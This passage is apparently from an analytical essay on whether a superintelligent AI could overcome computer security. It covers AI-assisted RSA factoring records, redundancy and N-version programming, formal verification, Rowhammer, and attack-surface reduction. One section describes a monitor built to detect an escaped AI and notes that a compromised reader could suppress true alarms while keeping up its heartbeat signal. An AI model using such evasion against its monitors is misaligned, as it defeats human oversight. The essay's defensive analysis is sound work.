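From 2020 the factoring record was 829 bits. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) says that computation ran on tens of thousands of machines for a few months and took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year). On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Scientific American reported that Lu seemingly hadn't used AI, though it mentioned conflicting accounts. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli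 GPU a AI agenti* credits AI agents and GPUs. Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

The 2020 record used a method called the number field sieve. It first collects a huge number of arithmetic relations connected with N, a job that many separate machines can share. It then combines them by solving a very large system of equations, and this stage is harder to divide. The running time is roughly

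T(N) ≈ exp((64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula omits factors that change slowly with N, so it is better for comparing numbers of similar size than for predicting a time in hours.

For an 829-bit number, ln N is about 829 × 0.693, or 574.6, and ln ln N is about 6.354, so the exponent is about 54.84. For 896 bits, ln N is about 621.1, ln ln N is about 6.431, and the exponent is about 56.74. The difference is 1.90, and e^1.90 is about 6.7. The 896-bit number therefore needed roughly seven times the work of the 829-bit one, or about 18,000 core-years in the unit Schneier used for the earlier record.

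*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. By this estimate, each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older processor cores. That overstates the saving, because a GPU costs much more than one core and uses much more power. But according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, describes the new ones as faster engineering, not a mathematical break.

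These records count against the claim that engineers quickly reach the limits of their hardware. The method was public and GPUs were common throughout those six years, yet nobody broke the record. Probably few people had both a thousand GPUs to spare and a reason to do the tedious rewriting of the software, and AI made that rewriting much easier. Hardware can evidently go underused for years in a field with fewer competitors than the games industry.

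By the same formula, this poses little threat to ordinary RSA keys. Most keys today use a 2,048-bit number, which would take about 35 billion times the work of the 896-bit one, or about a million years on a million GPUs. Some old equipment still uses 1,024-bit numbers, which would take about 30 times the work of the 896-bit one, or 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 GPUs could do that in about a month if the work divided perfectly.

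### Inventing a better way to train a model

Machine-learning research matters to the dispute because an AI that was good at it could help to build its successor. The forum essay argues that such an AI is unlikely to improve itself very quickly, because it would have to train each new design. The author estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and assumes that each level above human takes ten times as many as the one before. When the essay appeared, all the world's high-end GPUs together could do about 10^26 operations a day, by the author's estimate. An AI that controlled all of them would need about ten days to reach the first level above human using the higher figure, but only about two and a half hours using the lower one.

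This range is too wide to rule much out. The calculation is about speed, so it doesn't show how much better the best possible training method would be than today's. A more efficient method would need fewer operations, so the essay's conclusion depends on its claim that a sudden, very large improvement in AI software is unlikely. The author counts every year of smooth progress as evidence for that claim, but progress can be smooth for a long time even in a field with plenty of room to improve.

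Ideas are also harder to test in machine-learning research than in much of cryptography. A model can run a practical attack on a weakened cipher in hours or less and see whether it recovers the key. Testing a new training method requires training runs, which cost money and can give noisy results, so the same budget pays for fewer attempts.

### Gains from effort and gains from ideas

The room above the best human engineers differs between fields, and even between two ciphers. How a system gets ahead of humans also matters, because gains from effort and scale differ from gains from new ideas. The factoring records came from effort and scale, which bring fairly predictable gains. By the formula, a thousand times the computing Weis used would extend the record from 896 bits to only about 1,170.

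A new algorithm can save far more work than faster hardware. The number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve, whose running time is roughly exp(√(ln N · ln ln N)). For a 2,048-bit number, that change reduces the work by a factor of about 800 million, while using a GPU instead of a core saved a factor of about 600. The number field sieve's running time depends on ln N and ln ln N raised to the powers 1/3 and 2/3. A method for ordinary computers that changed those powers to 1/4 and 3/4 would factor a 2,048-bit number with less work than the 829-bit record took in 2020. No one has published such a method or proved that it can't exist, so the room for improvement in factoring could be close to nothing or large enough to break every RSA key in use.

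Effort and ideas are hard to separate. The fingerprint in the AES attack was a new idea, but Claude produced it after days of work and hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The symmetry in HAWK came from known tools, and one copy of the model had already discarded it. With enough attempts, a system can find ideas that a better thinker might have had at once, and it can be hard for an observer to tell which happened. These results don't settle whether a superintelligence would think in a qualitatively different way from the best humans, but they show that a system can find useful new ideas without doing so.

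Designers of secure systems can plan for effort and scale by estimating how much computing an attacker might have and choosing keys with a generous margin, which is why 2,048-bit keys easily survived the September records. They can't calculate a margin against an unknown idea in the same way. HAWK's designers chose key sizes to withstand known attacks, but a new attack using a single symmetry made those keys too short.

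## Whether systems can be designed to leave an attacker nothing to use

Even an attacker with a new idea needs a flaw to use it on. If no outsider could reach a usable flaw in a machine, it wouldn't matter how intelligent the outsider was. Engineers try to prevent such access by keeping the machine small, having several machines vote, proving that the software is correct, or cutting off parts that outsiders don't need to reach.

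### Small machines with few inputs

A machine is easiest to defend if it does only one job. Its designers can leave out anything the job doesn't need, fix the format of every message, and keep the program in read-only memory, where nothing an outsider sends can change it.

Suppose the clinic installs a box by its front door that accepts an eight-digit appointment number and nothing else. There are 100 million possible messages. If the box's response depends only on the latest message, a tester who tries a million per second will get through all of them in under two minutes and know what the box does in every case. A superintelligence would have the same 100 million messages to choose from. (It could still guess a valid number, or send someone with a crowbar.)

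Most useful systems can't be this simple. The clinic's booking program has to accept names, and perhaps letters and scans from other hospitals, so nobody can test every input. It also needs updates. If its only copy were in read-only memory, an attacker couldn't alter it, but the clinic couldn't fix the missing length check without replacing the chip. If the machine does accept updates, anyone who can get it to install their own controls it completely. Makers usually sign updates with a secret key so that machines can reject forgeries, which gives an attacker a reason to attack the maker instead.

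Designers can also divide a system so that the part that reads dangerous input can do little else. The engineer who listed the conditions for a Rowhammer attack worked out such a design for a system that watches the internet for an escaped AI, assuming that the AI takes over some of the computers that read the traffic. Every computer that reads traffic can report only through a small separate device, which sends an encrypted message with a few fixed fields, such as an address and a reason for suspicion. A central computer with no internet connection receives the reports, and people review them before anyone acts. Each reading computer also sends a signal many times a second, so the central computer will notice if one crashes.

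If the small device and the central computer work as intended, an AI that took over a reading computer could only raise false alarms or suppress a true one while keeping up the regular signal. But suppressing the alarm may be all an escaped AI needs. The engineer points out that the result would be the same if the detector had failed to recognise the AI, which could happen without any break-in. Dividing the system limits the damage, but the detector must still judge input from an opponent that may be cleverer than the detector's designers.

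### Three machines that vote

Engineers who worry about random faults often install several computers that do the same calculation. Suppose three computers vote on each result, the majority wins, and each computer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The system can give a wrong result only if at least two computers are wrong. There are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The chance of failure is therefore at most

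3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01 this is 0.0003 − 0.000002, or 0.000298. The system fails about once in 3,400 calculations, while a single computer fails once in 100. (If p were above one half, this arrangement would be worse than a single computer.)

Voting is a strong defence against Rowhammer, because an attacker would have to produce the same error in two separate machines at the same moment. But it doesn't protect the clinic if all three computers run the same booking program. A 21-letter name overwrites the staff number on each of them, so all three produce the same wrong result, that the patient is a member of staff.

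Even a few shared failures make the calculated risk much too low. If a tenth of each computer's failures affect all three at once, the system's chance of failure rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0012, and most of that comes from the shared failures.

One remedy is to have different people write separate versions of each program from the same requirements. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates this proposal to 1978. It depends on programmers making different mistakes, and *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether they do. Without consulting one another, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests,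 the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, including six that never failed, and the other four succeeded in more than 99 per cent. But on some inputs eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, even at the highest failure rates that fit these figures, the chance of at least one such input in a million tests would have been less than one in ten billion. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, such as the treatment of boundary cases. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

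The programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience, so professionals might share fewer mistakes. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. They had concluded only that designers should use the method with care and allow for shared errors when estimating reliability. Allowing for shared errors is hard in systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at such levels of reliability. Testers running one copy of a system that fails at most once in a billion hours would expect to wait more than 100,000 years for a failure.

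An attacker makes the problem worse because these probabilities are all for random inputs. Someone who could study the 27 programs would look for inputs on which many of them fail together. AI may also increase the number of shared mistakes. The Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they may contain the same misunderstandings.

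Comparing programs' outputs is more useful when a system can stop safely, which a hospital ventilator or a power grid cannot. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. An attacker who fooled one program could halt the trains, but would have to fool both in the same way to put two trains on the same piece of track.

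### Programs that come with a proof

Formal verification can cover every input, including those that no tester would think of. At the clinic, the property to prove might be that storing a name never changes the staff number. Logicians write this in the form {P} S {Q}, meaning that if P is true before the program carries out step S, then Q is true afterwards:

{staff = 0} store the name {staff = 0}

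To prove this, someone has to show that every letter goes into one of the 20 places set aside for the name. This is true of the first 20 letters, but the program doesn't prevent a 21st, so nobody can complete the proof. The failure shows which line needs a length check. Once the programmer adds the check, a single proof can cover every possible name.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) did this for the kernel of an operating system, the part with unlimited access to the machine. They specified how the kernel should respond to every request, then proved that its 8,700 lines of C code never do anything the specification doesn't allow. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step of the proof. If their assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or perform an unsafe operation, whatever an attacker sends it.

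The team had to design the kernel with the proof in mind. They kept it small by running the programs that control devices outside it, and they avoided most situations in which one task interrupts another. About 80 per cent of the properties they proved concerned invariants, facts that must stay true throughout, for example that every link in a list points to the right place. Invariants took a lot of work to prove because any line in the kernel might break one, so the team had to check each invariant against every line.

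According to Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, the seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and took about 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. The Linux kernel has about 3,600 times as much code as seL4. At the same rate, a proof for Linux would take about 40,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because Linux has more code that could break each invariant and nobody designed it to be easy to prove correct.

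AI has made much longer proofs possible since then. The computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis has 87 times as many lines as the seL4 proof. Line counts don't measure effort and are only roughly comparable across proof languages, so we can't tell from this ratio how many of the 40,000 person-years AI could save. But writing the proof is clearly much less of an obstacle than it was in 2009.

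Deciding what to prove is still difficult. Mathematicians have a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, even though no one has proved it, but the clinic never wrote down that patients may cancel only their own appointments. A correct proof that omits this rule would leave the flaw in place. An AI could draft the specification, but someone who knows the clinic would have to read it and notice what was missing.

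### Below the specification

Klein and colleagues assumed the correctness of the compiler (the program that turns C into the processor's instructions), 600 lines of lower-level code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware. They acknowledged this, writing that verification "always must make fundamental assumptions". Some of the assumptions have since become unnecessary. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe further proofs in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, including one that the kernel's binary code behaves as its C code specifies and one that the kernel enforces its rules about who may access what.

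The hardware is harder to deal with. If an attacker used Rowhammer to change a number in the kernel's memory, every theorem about the program would still be true, but the machine would no longer be running that program. Thomas Dullien (also known as Halvar Flake), a security researcher at OpenAI, said in a September 2026 talk, *An age of experimentation*, that he learned from Rowhammer that computers are only "average case deterministic". Generations of engineers have made them do the same thing every time in ordinary use, but an attacker can look for the exceptions.

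The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that designers can extend proofs down to this level, and that the proofs would hold even against a superintelligence, because it can't prove a false theorem in a sound system of logic or break a law of physics. People can also rely on a proof without being as clever as its author. A machine could run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and a short, simple checker could verify each proof. A superintelligence could then write both the program and the proof without anyone having to trust it.

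To prevent Rowhammer attacks, Omohundro suggests a mathematical model of the memory chip that includes its materials and electromagnetic effects. Engineers could use this model to identify every dangerous pattern of memory access, then translate programs into equivalent ones that provably never produce those patterns. Chip companies already use formal methods, and Intel funded them heavily after a division error in its Pentium processor in the 1990s. But Omohundro says this work has concentrated on the logic of digital circuits, and he accepts that the physical part won't be easy.

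Any proof about a chip is only a proof about a model of the chip. In 2005 an engineer could reasonably have written a model in which reading one row of memory does not affect neighbouring rows. A proof based on that model could have been flawless and still useless against Rowhammer. Thompson's circuit and the accidental radio also worked through effects that the usual models left out. Physical law limits what an attacker can do with a chip, but designers can work out those limits only if they know which effects matter and how far each chip differs from its design.

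Designers don't need to know everything about a system. They could prove that a memory chip is safe as long as every cell holds more than a certain charge, then test each chip and throw away those that fall short. Digital circuits tolerate noise in the same way. But cells age after the test, and the approach works only for effects that somebody has thought of and measured. The large-gap view predicts that a superintelligence would find effects that nobody has noticed.

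Even a proof that covers only software would rule out many of the flaws that attackers use. Most of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, which a proof like seL4's excludes. Someone attacking fully verified software would need a hardware flaw, a gap in the specification or a person to deceive. A superintelligence might find any of these, but most of the vulnerabilities that AI systems discovered in 2026 would be useless against a machine running such software.

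### Closing off code that outsiders don't need

Nobody is going to rewrite all existing software and prove it correct soon, so defenders also try to reduce its attack surface. Suppose the clinic's program once let patients attach a photograph. The clinic has turned this feature off, but the program still reads any photograph it receives before checking whether the feature is on. If the code that reads photographs has a flaw, a patient can exploit it. If the program checks first, it never runs that code, so patients can't exploit the flaw even if nobody ever discovers it.

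In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, Rohlf (2026) argues that limiting the code attackers can reach scales better than repairing flaws one at a time. Fixing one critical vulnerability doesn't show how many remain, whereas closing off a piece of code makes every flaw in it harder to reach. Rohlf's team at Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach but didn't need to, and it reported 493 issues. Eleven of the projects were supposed to limit some functions to logged-in users, and all 11 had code that someone could reach without logging in. Anthropic said that these findings were not immediately exploitable on their own.

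Many of the other issues came from settings that interfere with one another. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that the projects had more than 17,000 settings, of which 3,842 affected a security control. Even if those 3,842 were spread evenly over the 25 projects, there would be more than 290,000 pairs of settings within the same project. Claude found 162 risky combinations that the software accepted without any warning, and 94 of them turned a protection off. In one conflict, which was 21 years old, a setting that should only have delayed an identity check cancelled it, so a server that its owner had restricted to trusted visitors would have let anyone in. Each setting looks sensible separately, so this is a modest example of the kind of flaw that Ruthenis expects people to miss when they check one part at a time.

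Attempts to close off code can also fail. *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes about 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Outsiders could reach this code even if the administrator had excluded the method it supported. The maintainers moved the check earlier, and Claude then found two gaps in the repair.

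Halvar Flake, who works at OpenAI and has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, commented on the study that "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." His comment also fits the engineering objection, which concerns what the attacker can control. But a method that reliably reduces the number of ways in may not reduce it enough. Suppose an average of λ flaws are scattered at random through the reachable code. The chance that there are none at all is e^(−λ). Reducing λ from 50 to 5 would make breaking in much harder for a human attacker who finds one flaw in a hundred. An attacker who finds every flaw would still get in more than 99 per cent of the time. λ must fall to around 0.5 before the system has a good chance, about 61 per cent, of having no reachable flaws.

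Several barriers in a row improve the defender's odds. Suppose an attacker needs a flaw in each of three barriers, and each barrier has an average of 0.5 flaws. Each barrier then has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one flaw, and the chance that all three do is 0.39³, or about 6 per cent. This again assumes that the barriers are independent, so the same programmers should probably not write all three.

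### How quickly repairs reach real machines

Most machines in use have few of these protections, and their owners depend on fixes. Maintainers have been slow to fix the flaws that AI systems find. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger in November 2026, seven months after Anthropic began Project Glasswing. That was about 4 per cent of the 5,276 that Garrity considered real and distinct. Anthropic counted 629 fixed flaws, about 12 per cent of those it had reported.

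Fixes may be slow to appear in Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure ledger. Garrity's earlier *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 there, although Anthropic had already mentioned 88 published advisories. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found "something fishy" in the spring figures and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Even by Anthropic's own count, maintainers received about 21 reports a day between 22 May and 2 November but fixed only about three a day.

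Some of those reports didn't need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without outside review, and warns that they may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, received 45 reports. After examining 34, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. Curl is one of the most heavily reviewed programs in the world, so this may be a sign that careful people can leave little for an AI to find. But Stenberg still had to read the reports, and in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) he says that judging one takes hours to days, while the repair is usually quick.

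AI could help write repairs, but maintainers would have to check those too. Half of the AI-written repairs in one study didn't work, according to the podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). Large companies seem to be coping better than volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many repairs as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

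Once a repair is written, it still has to reach the machines. For the server firmware flaw this is likely to take months, because hardware makers have to adapt the repair from EDK II's maintainers to their own products, and owners then have to install it on servers they may be reluctant to restart. If writing a repair takes two weeks and delivering it takes six months, an AI that writes it in a day shortens the whole process by about 7 per cent.

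Attackers can use the delay, because a published repair shows them where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council reports that Claude Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises organisations to repair programs that face the internet within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Few hardware makers could deliver new firmware that fast.

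### Who gains in the end

Anthropic believes AI will ultimately give defenders the edge, according to Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*. There are good reasons to think so. A company can search its program for flaws before anyone else sees it, with the full source code and unlimited attempts. It needs to fix each flaw only once for all its customers, and it can also prove parts of the code correct and close off code that attackers could use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells models for this work, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

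*Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) focuses on machines already in use. Its example is an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. The owner needs a budget and several approvals to replace it, while an attacker, who needs neither, can use AI to try exploits on tens of thousands of such machines at once.

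Ellis's account fits the repair figures of 2026 better, and old equipment will probably remain the easier target for years. Anthropic's prediction could still come true for new software. But the prediction assumes that defenders have models about as good as the attackers', which would not be true if the attacker were the first superintelligence. Defenders searching with weaker models might miss flaws that it could find. They would have to rely on protections that work even against a more intelligent attacker, such as disconnected machines, very small sets of inputs, secret random keys and proofs that a simple program can check. Owners would also need these in place before the superintelligence attacked, including on equipment that now waits months for a single repair.
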